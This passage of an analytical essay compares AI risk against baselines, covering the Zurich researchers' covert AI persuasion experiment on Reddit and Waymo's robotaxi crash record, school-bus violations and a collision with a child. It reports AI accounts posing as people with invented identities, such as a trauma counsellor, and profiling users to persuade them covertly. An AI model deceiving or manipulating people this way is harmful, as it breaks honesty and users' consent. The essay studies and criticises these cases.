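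The researchers' draft cites the committee's approval. The university later told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study after leaving (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

The moderators asked the university to oppose publication of the study. The ethics commission replied that the study offered important insights and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal", so suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The commission was judging whether a finished study should be published, and was not applying the American definition of minimal risk. It also issued the principal investigator a formal warning.

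The moderators published the correspondence on 26 April 2025. They said they would have refused permission because the forum is "a decidedly human space", and argued that such experiments harm communities as well as individuals. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish, and the committee promised to consult online communities before future experiments.

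### The argument from everyday life on Reddit

The best argument for calling the risk minimal is based on what members of the forum already do. They ask strangers to change their minds, and they can't check whether someone who claims to be a nurse is one. They may also be arguing with software. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, describe bots as "endemic" to Reddit, including undercover ones that post provocative comments. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers told the forum their accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, which they called negligible beside the forum's 7,000. That is at most about one post in 470. On this view, members who unknowingly took part in the experiment had much the same experience as other members.

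Some evidence also suggests that covert persuasion by AI has little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot. They secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a very small amount.

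The volume figure is less reassuring for the people the team replied to. Jaidka and Ahmed's 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, nearly one discussion per comment. Anyone whose post the software selected received a reply written to change their mind, no matter how many thousands of other posts the forum carried that day.

Many of the bots already on Reddit openly identify themselves and do useful jobs such as explaining rules. Under Reddit's informal code for bots, developers should put "bot" in the account name. Nobody involved seems to have measured how many covert bots were active on r/changemyview. Reddit was also trying to keep covert bots out, and it hid the posts of 21 of the team's 34 accounts within two weeks.

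The chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. Its covert arguments were short asides, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation. When other participants discussed basic income directly with a chatbot that argued against them, one conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the covert arguments did. The median Zurich comment was 226 words long and argued directly against the original poster's view, so it was probably closer to the direct conversations.

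### Whether unconsented exposure belongs in the baseline

If the everyday-life baseline includes everything that happens to people, it includes things done to them against their will. Frequent burglaries on a street don't make another break-in minimal risk. The earlier objection that common risks are not necessarily acceptable is especially strong here because the forum had a written rule against undisclosed AI.

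Reddit members gain nothing from being deceived about who is arguing with them, and they had little chance of protecting themselves. The researchers reported that no member ever suspected the experiment's comments of being AI-written. Both points weigh against the argument that people who keep using Reddit, knowing it has bots, accept the risk.

A more defensible baseline would include only what members had agreed to, which was argument from strangers, some of it blunt or upsetting. Against that baseline, an AI reply about teachers' pay that invents no personal history adds little risk, but a reply from a supposed trauma counsellor could lead someone to disclose abuse or act on advice they wrongly believe is professional. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), thought this persona would probably have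 disqualified the study from the low-risk category because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. Some people do share them on Reddit, but they usually choose whom to tell. Hurst also acknowledged that a committee might not have foreseen the persona.

Even the harmless replies involved people in research without asking them. That is wrong even when the risk is low, and it is a separate wrong from exposing them to danger. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the American conditions for waiving consent. The risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm participants' rights and welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and participants should get further information afterwards where appropriate.

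The Zurich team argued that people behave differently once they know that someone may try to persuade them. Velez and colleagues obtained consent anyway, telling participants that they might see persuasive information but not what the chatbot would argue or when. Consent made the study less realistic, and they acknowledge that the warning may have weakened the effect, but they could still do the research.

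### Personal profiles and a growing number of bots

Any stranger on Reddit can read a member's old posts, but few would go through 100 of them to work out the member's ethnicity and politics before replying to a post about, say, house prices. The profiling made no clear difference to persuasion. Personalised replies earned deltas at almost the same rate as generic ones, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. If persuasion were the only possible harm, personalising the replies would appear to add almost no risk.

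But profiling also affects privacy, whether or not the reply convinces anyone. Comparing the replies with ordinary arguments misses this harm. A defender could instead compare them with online advertising, since advertisers profile people every day, but that raises the question of consent again. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the profiling pointed to possible violations of the law.

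Counting existing bots in the baseline also makes it easier to justify new ones. Suppose 100 research teams each added 15 AI posts a day to the forum's 7,000. Each team could truthfully say it had added about 0.2%, yet together they would write 1,500 posts a day, or nearly 18% of the new total. A later team could then count all of those posts as a normal part of the forum. The baseline shifts in the same way when AI companies compare new models with those already released. To prevent this on the forum, an ethics committee would have to leave covert bots out of the baseline or set one limit for all such studies combined. The moderators opposed publication out of a similar worry that it would encourage more experiments on the forum.

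### Facebook's emotional-contagion study

Facebook's defenders had used a similar argument a decade earlier. In 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors reported an experiment on 689,003 users, none of whom had been asked to take part. For one week in January 2012, Facebook omitted some of their friends' positive posts from some users' news feeds and some negative posts from other users' feeds. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which the researchers could detect only because the sample was so large.

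Defenders pointed out that Facebook's software was already choosing which posts each user saw. The experiment replaced one hidden selection with another, and the usual one might have been worse for people's mood. Facebook said it needed to understand how its service affected users' emotions, according to Swissinfo, but later admitted it had done the study the wrong way.

The best reply is that Facebook had created the baseline itself. If a company may treat changes that users never requested as part of their everyday lives, then the more it manipulates their feeds, the more manipulation it can call minimal risk. The purpose also differed, because Facebook normally selected posts to interest people but in the experiment withheld cheerful ones to find out whether users would become more negative. The tiny average effect is good evidence that most people came to little harm, but a few vulnerable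 users could have reacted strongly without changing the average much.

This reply doesn't apply directly to the Zurich team, because they had not created Reddit's bot problem. But they were breaking the rules of a service they didn't run, whereas Facebook was at least changing its own.

### What the other two baselines would have asked

A human-performance baseline would compare the AI comments with comments by people, and the researchers had already done this for persuasion. Their AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of members' comments. The personalised ones outperformed 98% of the forum's "experts", members who had already earned at least 30 deltas. These results weaken the claim that the AI comments only added more of what members already encountered.

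The replies' success rate doesn't show that they were more harmful, because the posters had asked to be persuaded. The forum exists for good arguments that change people's minds. The same success rate is worrying when the argument depends on a false life story, because more people are misled. A fair comparison would therefore need to cover honesty and accuracy as well as deltas. It would also have to specify the human standard, since a commenter who lies about being a rape survivor is a much lower standard than one who argues in good faith.

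The non-deployment baseline is what would have happened to the same people if the team had never posted. Reddit's other bots would have been there either way, so their presence can't make the experiment look safer. The experiment added the effect of an extra reply, the profile of its recipient, and the reaction when members found out.

One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Velez and colleagues found a faint sign of the same problem. Users of their covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly less willing to keep using it, even though nobody had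 told them about its instructions.

Much of the distress on Reddit came from learning about the experiment. That distress was a foreseeable part of the study's risk, because researchers who deceive participants are expected to tell them afterwards. A team that never told them might appear to have done less harm only because it skipped this step.

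## Waymo's crash record against the average human driver

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Police there have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, so researchers can compare the harm from this AI system with the harm from human drivers.

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, released a study comparing Waymo's driverless cars with people driving in the same areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the human drivers' 4.06. Both rates depend on what the researchers counted as a crash, and the human rate also depends on which drivers and roads they included.

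### From 977 incidents to 64 comparable crashes

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until June 2025, its order covered almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Few people would call the police about such a scrape, so comparing all company reports with police records of human crashes would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

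The researchers began with 1,692 reports that Waymo and other companies filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 separate incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 cases.

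For each case, the authors asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. The sensor condition matters because a light bump can break a sensor and disable a robotaxi. The authors always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but generally not an incident in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed any disagreements.

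They answered "yes" for 80 cases, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They counted the maybes as crashes, which works against the robotaxis. Of the resulting 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those cars had no human driver. The study's counts also show how much the result depends on this judgement:

| Waymo driverless incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
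|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the study's choice) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All, however minor | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is an unfair comparison because the human rate leaves out minor scrapes. But the authors had to separate minor scrapes from other crashes using descriptions written by the companies, nearly all of them partly blacked out.

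As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the company reports and found them in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the "yes" cases. They took this as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes. However, those percentages imply about 180 incidents with some police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. This doesn't prove an undercount, because police may come to a stalled robotaxi when they wouldn't come to an ordinary car. Even if the true number of Waymo crashes were 13% higher, Waymo's crash rate would still be about 64% below the human one.

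### Matching the roads, years and cities

To measure human drivers' crash record, Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes from the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They counted crashes in each area from the first year of the study period in which Waymo operated there without a driver: 2021 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco, 2023 in Los Angeles and 2024 in Austin. They left out interstates and freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. They took human mileage from federal estimates and Waymo's mileage from the company.

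| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

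The 95% confidence interval puts Waymo's overall crash rate 60% to 75% below the human rate. The Austin figure is nearly meaningless, because one fewer crash would have put Waymo 48% below the human rate.

The combined human rate weights Los Angeles heavily, because the city had 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's mileage lowers the human figure to about 3.84 and Waymo's advantage to 67%, so the mix of cities hardly affects the total.

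The result applies only to Waymo. Its rival Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, accounted for 141 of the 736 cases. The authors thought 35% of Cruise's cases were possibly worth reporting to the police, against 18% of Waymo's. But only Waymo published the mileage they needed, so they couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise or any other company. A company with a bad record has little reason to volunteer its mileage, and the law doesn't require it to.

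### How the human baseline moves

The measured human crash rate can change even when people drive no differently. In Phoenix, police recorded about 111,000 crash involvements in 2023 and 110,000 in 2024. The official estimate of miles driven fell from 24.3 billion to 19.8 billion, so the crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. With the 2023 human rate, Waymo's 2024 crash rate in Phoenix would be 79% lower than the human rate instead of 83% lower. The researchers ran checks and found that such jumps didn't change their overall conclusion.

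States also differ in which crashes drivers must report. Arizona's threshold was $300 of damage, while California and Texas used $1,000. The lower threshold probably brings more minor crashes into the Phoenix baseline, which makes human drivers there look worse than drivers in the other cities.

Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles can nearly halve the human baseline. According to Waymo, for every million miles driven in 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. The IIHS study counts crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison.

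Leaving out freeways only partly matches the roads that Waymo and human drivers use. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and none happened where it was above 45, compared with 20% of human crashes. Slow streets make severe crashes less likely, which favours Waymo. But Waymo drives in dense districts, where crashes are more frequent, and 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. The researchers couldn't correct for speed or darkness because nobody had mileage data broken down by either.

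Vehicle type probably matters less. The IIHS baseline includes trucks and motorcycles, while Waymo's fleet consists of passenger vehicles, but passenger vehicles account for over 90% of the miles people drive in urban areas. A baseline limited to new cars would be harder to beat, because new cars tend to have better safety equipment than the average car.

Empty cars make a bigger difference to the injury figures. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. Of the crashes with empty cars, 19% involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of those with occupied cars. If the two rates had both been 45%, the reduction would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%.

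Whether to make that correction depends on the question. A passenger choosing a ride wants to know the risk with someone in the car. A city comparing its streets with and without robotaxis can count it as a benefit that an empty car may crash without hurting anyone, but it should also count the extra miles robotaxis drive to reach their next customers. At the study's rates, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 3.2 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before total crashes rose. They could reach that point more easily if many of their passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home.

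### Waymo's own studies and the problem of unreported crashes

Americans report about half of all crashes to the police, and about two-thirds of those with injuries. To account for this, the IIHS researchers counted only the Waymo crashes that an ordinary person would have reported. Waymo's researchers instead add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human baseline.

A 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues used this method on 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes only in the broad category of crashes with any injury, not in the categories for serious injuries or airbag deployments. If 32% of crashes go unreported, the police know about 68 of every 100, so dividing the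 police figure by 0.68 estimates the true number and raises the human baseline by 47%.

Waymo announced its latest figures on 24 September 2026, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in five areas, now including Atlanta. It reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human baseline of 3.77. That is 82% lower, or an estimated 841 fewer crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%.

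The IIHS study found nearly the same percentage, 81%, from much lower rates: 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for people. Both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times as high because it counts minor injuries on both sides that the IIHS researchers left out on both sides. The close agreement suggests that neither way of handling unreported crashes distorts the overall comparison much. The individual cities agree less well:

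| Area | IIHS human rate, injury crashes per million miles | The same rate divided by 0.68 | Waymo's human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, unreported crashes account for nearly all of the difference between the two baselines. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is still more than three times as high after adjusting for them. The most likely reason is that the IIHS area includes Oakland and the surrounding suburbs, while Waymo starts from county figures and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

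Waymo's approach comes closer to estimating what would have happened with human drivers on the same streets, so it's probably the better baseline for San Francisco. But it depends on a statistical model developed by Waymo itself. Using 1.87 for San Francisco instead would remove about 400 of the 841 crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided. Waymo's crash rate there would still be 64% below the human baseline, rather than 90% below.

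Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues largely agree, calling their own method of reading every crash description unsustainable as fleets grow. They want the government to require standardised mileage reports. But Waymo publishes the case numbers and mileage behind its figures, so outside researchers can redo the calculation with a different baseline.

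### What zero deaths in 50 million miles can show

No Waymo car in the IIHS study was in a fatal crash, but deaths are so rare per mile that 50 million miles is too small a sample for this to be strong evidence.

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at an average rate of *r* per mile, independently of one another. The chance of having none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

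e^(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *rm* ≈ 3

With *m* at 50 million miles, the bound is 3 ÷ 50 million, or about 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with a higher true rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

Human drivers in the study had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would average 1.1 fatal crashes and have about a one-in-three chance of none. Zero deaths is also compatible with a rate well over twice the human one. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the upper bound on its rate down to the human rate.

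Waymo has since driven twice that distance, but its published figures combine deaths with serious injuries. They imply about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with 58 expected at the human baseline rate. At the IIHS study's human rate, there would have been about six fatal crashes alone. If none of Waymo's three crashes was fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 0.25% chance of doing that well. If all three were fatal, the chance would have been about 15%. Waymo also leaves out cases for which it hasn't yet obtained a police report, so the true number of serious crashes could be somewhat higher.

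Researchers rely on injuries and airbag deployments because they happen often enough to measure. They assume that a fleet with far fewer of these will also have fewer deaths. The types of crash Waymo avoids provide decent support for this assumption. The 56.7-million-mile study found 96% fewer crashes at intersections, where 27% of fatal crashes happen.

The assumption would fail if the software had a rare fault that caused few minor crashes but occasionally a severe one. People make mistakes separately, whereas one software update can give thousands of cars the same fault within a few weeks. Most of the miles in Waymo's record also come from older versions of its software, so a good record is weaker evidence about the newest version.

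### The objection that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers

As SAE Update pointed out, the average driver's record includes the worst drivers, so beating it may be too easy. Teoh and colleagues agree that a robotaxi isn't "safe" just because it has fewer crashes than people do. They consider it legitimate to ask how well people could drive, as well as how well they actually drive.

Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the status quo, which includes drunk drivers. It also says that a local crash rate for sober drivers is difficult to produce, because police records give some idea of how many crashes involved a drunk driver, but nobody records how many miles people drove drunk. Waymo tests its software against a model of an attentive driver, and British law sets its standard at a careful and competent driver, but neither provides a crash rate to compare with 1.28.

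If impaired and distracted drivers covered 10% of the miles and had half of all crashes, the remaining drivers would have about 2.3 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 43% lower. For the remaining drivers to match Waymo, the impaired and distracted drivers would have to account for 72% of all crashes with the same share of miles. A very careful driver may well match Waymo, but the margin is too large to dismiss as an effect of including bad drivers in the average.

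Careful drivers also can't avoid every crash that other people cause. In 53 of Waymo's 64 crashes, its car was not the one that struck the other vehicle or person. The authors judged Waymo's car a likely or possible main contributor in only 10. Waymo's cars hit another car from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the confidence interval for the second figure just includes no difference.

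The objection is strongest for individual decisions. A sober, attentive person deciding whether to drive home or take a robotaxi learns little from a comparison with the average driver, and her friend who has been drinking could benefit far more than the average driver would. But a city regulator has to consider both of them and everyone they might hit, so the average is a reasonable starting point.

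### Whether a lower average hides new victims

A lower total can also hide a transfer of risk, as in the earlier example of a metro with fewer collisions but more deaths at the platform edge. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, which may be a sign of this. But Waymo had only three such crashes, when two or three would be expected at the human rate, and the confidence interval runs from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

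Waymo's larger dataset makes the suspicion much less plausible. It contains 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. These categories are too broad to show directly whether children, for instance, are worse off, but the small totals limit how much harm could be hidden. If children made up a tenth of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes, or about nine, Waymo's number would be below expectation even if all seven of its crashes involved children.

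This reasoning works for large groups. But the expected number of crashes involving children getting on and off school buses is probably close to zero in any one fleet's mileage, so the crash data might not show a new danger to them until a car hit one of them.

### Illegal passing of school buses

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began breaking this rule repeatedly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour. A car would stop or slow for the bus, then drive on to get out of the way because its software determined that it might be blocking the bus or another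 priority vehicle.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October into Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. One car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district said that five of the violations came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service.

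Waymo's illegal passes of school buses didn't affect its crash rate, because no car hit anyone. The company still formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December, after its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall report doesn't include those figures or the number of buses Waymo's cars had stopped for correctly, so nobody can use it to calculate whether Waymo's cars or human drivers were worse. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the November update had made its cars better than people at this task (*Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*).

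An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how bad the human baseline can be. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car stopping first for a school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth vehicle went by. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by the vehicle behind it.

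Five other vehicles did the same thing as the robotaxi, and a person made the mistake that set the robotaxi moving. Its behaviour was ordinary by the standard of the other drivers on that street, but it was still illegal. The law requires every driver to stop, even when others don't, and a driver can't avoid a ticket by pointing to a good accident record.

Some officials think the public holds robotaxis to an unfair standard. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices. In response to the IIHS study, he said people expect the cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills thousands (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). He told Smart Cities Dive that data from millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video".

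Waymo's crash record is a good argument against banning it over one incident. If the company had suspended service during school hours, people would have driven some of those trips, and by the IIHS figures they would have crashed more often. The record is a weaker argument against a recall, because Waymo can correct the fault without taking the cars off the road. Under the British industrial test of what is reasonably practicable, a software correction that reaches every car in two weeks costs little, whether or not the fleet is already safer than human drivers.

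On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the school-bus violations. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete, and that schools in Atlanta had recorded six violations, in addition to Austin's 19. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

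## The Santa Monica collision: comparison with an attentive driver

A fleet's crash rate doesn't show whether a better driver would have avoided a particular crash. Waymo tried to answer that question after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The car braked from about 17 miles per hour (mph) to under 6 mph before hitting her, and Waymo said a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo compared the car with a simulated driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted, so the earlier objection about average drivers doesn't apply. But the simulation starts only when the danger appears, and it assumes the human driver approaches at the same speed as the car.

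### The collision

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, draws on video from the school and the car. At about 8:30 in the morning, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. The empty car turned onto 24th Street and passed five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The car hit her near its right headlight, which suggests she had almost cleared its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

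Early accounts placed the girl behind a double-parked SUV, a description that comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's later account and Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), put the SUV in the queue. The difference is small for an approaching driver, since a child can step out from behind a double-parked vehicle or a queued one.

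### How the simulated driver works

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* attributes the 14 mph figure to "our peer-reviewed model" but doesn't name the model. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman links the claim to a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). Waymo (2022) had used NIEON to help decide when its cars could operate without a human driver and to evaluate new software. The company acknowledges that no real person is always this attentive.

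Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo runs the comparison:

1. Waymo's software drives the simulated car until another road user creates a danger that calls for hard braking or swerving.
2. The modelled human takes over at the same position and speed.
3. After a response time, the human either brakes in a straight line or brakes while swerving left or right. Braking builds up over about 0.3 seconds to 8.3 metres per second squared, a hard stop.
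4. The simulation shows whether the car hits anything and how fast, and the researchers convert this into a probability of serious injury.

The response time is the hardest part to set. People react at different speeds depending on how a danger develops, and a fixed delay, though simple, would not account for this. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that it is also often unclear when to "start the clock". For example, a car ahead may slow gradually before its driver brakes hard.

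Waymo treats a reaction as a change of belief. For example, a driver expects the car ahead to keep moving, sees evidence that it is stopping, and acts once the evidence is sufficient. Analysts mark when the surprising evidence begins and ends, and a statistical model predicts the response time from the interval between them. Waymo fitted this model to real crashes and near-crashes involving drivers who were watching the road. NIEON uses a single estimated response time for each situation, although response times vary among attentive people.

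*Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents the method and was published in a peer-reviewed journal. That doesn't validate the Santa Monica simulation itself, and Waymo's post gives no response time, braking figures or margin of error for it.

### Tests on fatal crashes in Arizona

Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, tested NIEON on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results. After exclusions, 72 crashes remained. The researchers replaced the human drivers in these reconstructions with Waymo's software.

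When the software replaced the driver who had started the trouble, in 52 simulations, no crash occurred. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. Three of these were rear-end crashes that the car in front could not have prevented. In 20, the software avoided the danger without any emergency manoeuvre. The remaining 16 allowed a comparison with NIEON:

| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
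|---|---|---|
| All crashes prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Intersection crashes prevented | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on crashes prevented | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software did better mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of NIEON's six collisions, the modelled human had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. But the difference was only two crashes, and both drivers avoided every pedestrian, so the test is weak evidence of which would do better in a case like Santa Monica. Scanlon and colleagues published the same figures through the engineering society SAE in April 2026.

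In one of the Arizona cases, the real driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned across the road. The simulation gave NIEON, the modelled attentive driver, the same speed as Waymo's software, which drove at the limit. NIEON's risk of serious injury came out slightly higher than the real driver's, only because it was travelling faster.

### The difference between 14 mph and 6 mph

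The energy of a moving car grows with the square of its speed, so the difference between the two impacts is larger than the speeds suggest:

(14 ÷ 6)² ≈ 5.4

By Waymo's figures, the modelled human driver would have hit the girl with about 5.4 times as much energy as the car did. The slower impact was clearly less dangerous, though the risk of injury doesn't rise in exact proportion to energy.

If both drivers brake as NIEON does, this advantage comes from the car starting to brake only about a quarter of a second before the modelled human would have. A person who reacted a tenth of a second faster than the model would have hit her at between 11 and 12 mph, and one who reacted a tenth of a second slower at about 16 mph. The energy ratio would range from about 4 to 7. The car does better throughout that range, so Waymo's claim about the emergency itself is plausible even if its 14 mph figure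 is somewhat wrong.

### Starting the comparison on the approach

Koopman thinks the comparison starts too late, because a child appearing between stopped vehicles at drop-off time is an ordinary event that a careful driver would already have allowed for. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Waymo's Arizona study also supports his emphasis on how a driver behaves before an emergency. Of the 36 crashes that the responding driver could have avoided, the software prevented 20 by driving cautiously beforehand and 12 by emergency manoeuvres.

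A rough calculation shows how much the approach could have mattered in Santa Monica. It assumes that the girl comes into view at the same distance from the car in both cases, that both drivers brake as NIEON does, and that the human takes half a second to a second to react.

| Approach speed | Attentive human | Waymo's car |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits at about 14 mph (Waymo's simulation) | Hit at under 6 mph (actual collision) |
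| 15 mph | Hits at about 7–9 mph | Stops in time |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The car does at least as well in every row as a human driving at the same speed. But a human approaching at 13 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl, despite reacting more slowly than the car, which approached at 17 mph and hit her.

At 15 mph, the car would have stopped before the point of impact, even if it had started braking no earlier. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 gives 289 − 36 = 253, while stopping from 15 gives 225.

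The speed limit rose from 15 to 25 mph about 40 feet before the point of impact. Just before it braked, the car was travelling at 17 mph, 8 mph below the new limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, which is possible but doesn't follow from the published figures. A car leaving the slower zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within about 30 feet by accelerating gently, and this one had recently made a turn.

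Koopman acknowledges that he doesn't know whether the car had adjusted its driving because of the school. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, has asked Waymo to release its video, which would show what was visible as the car approached and what the girl did before she emerged.

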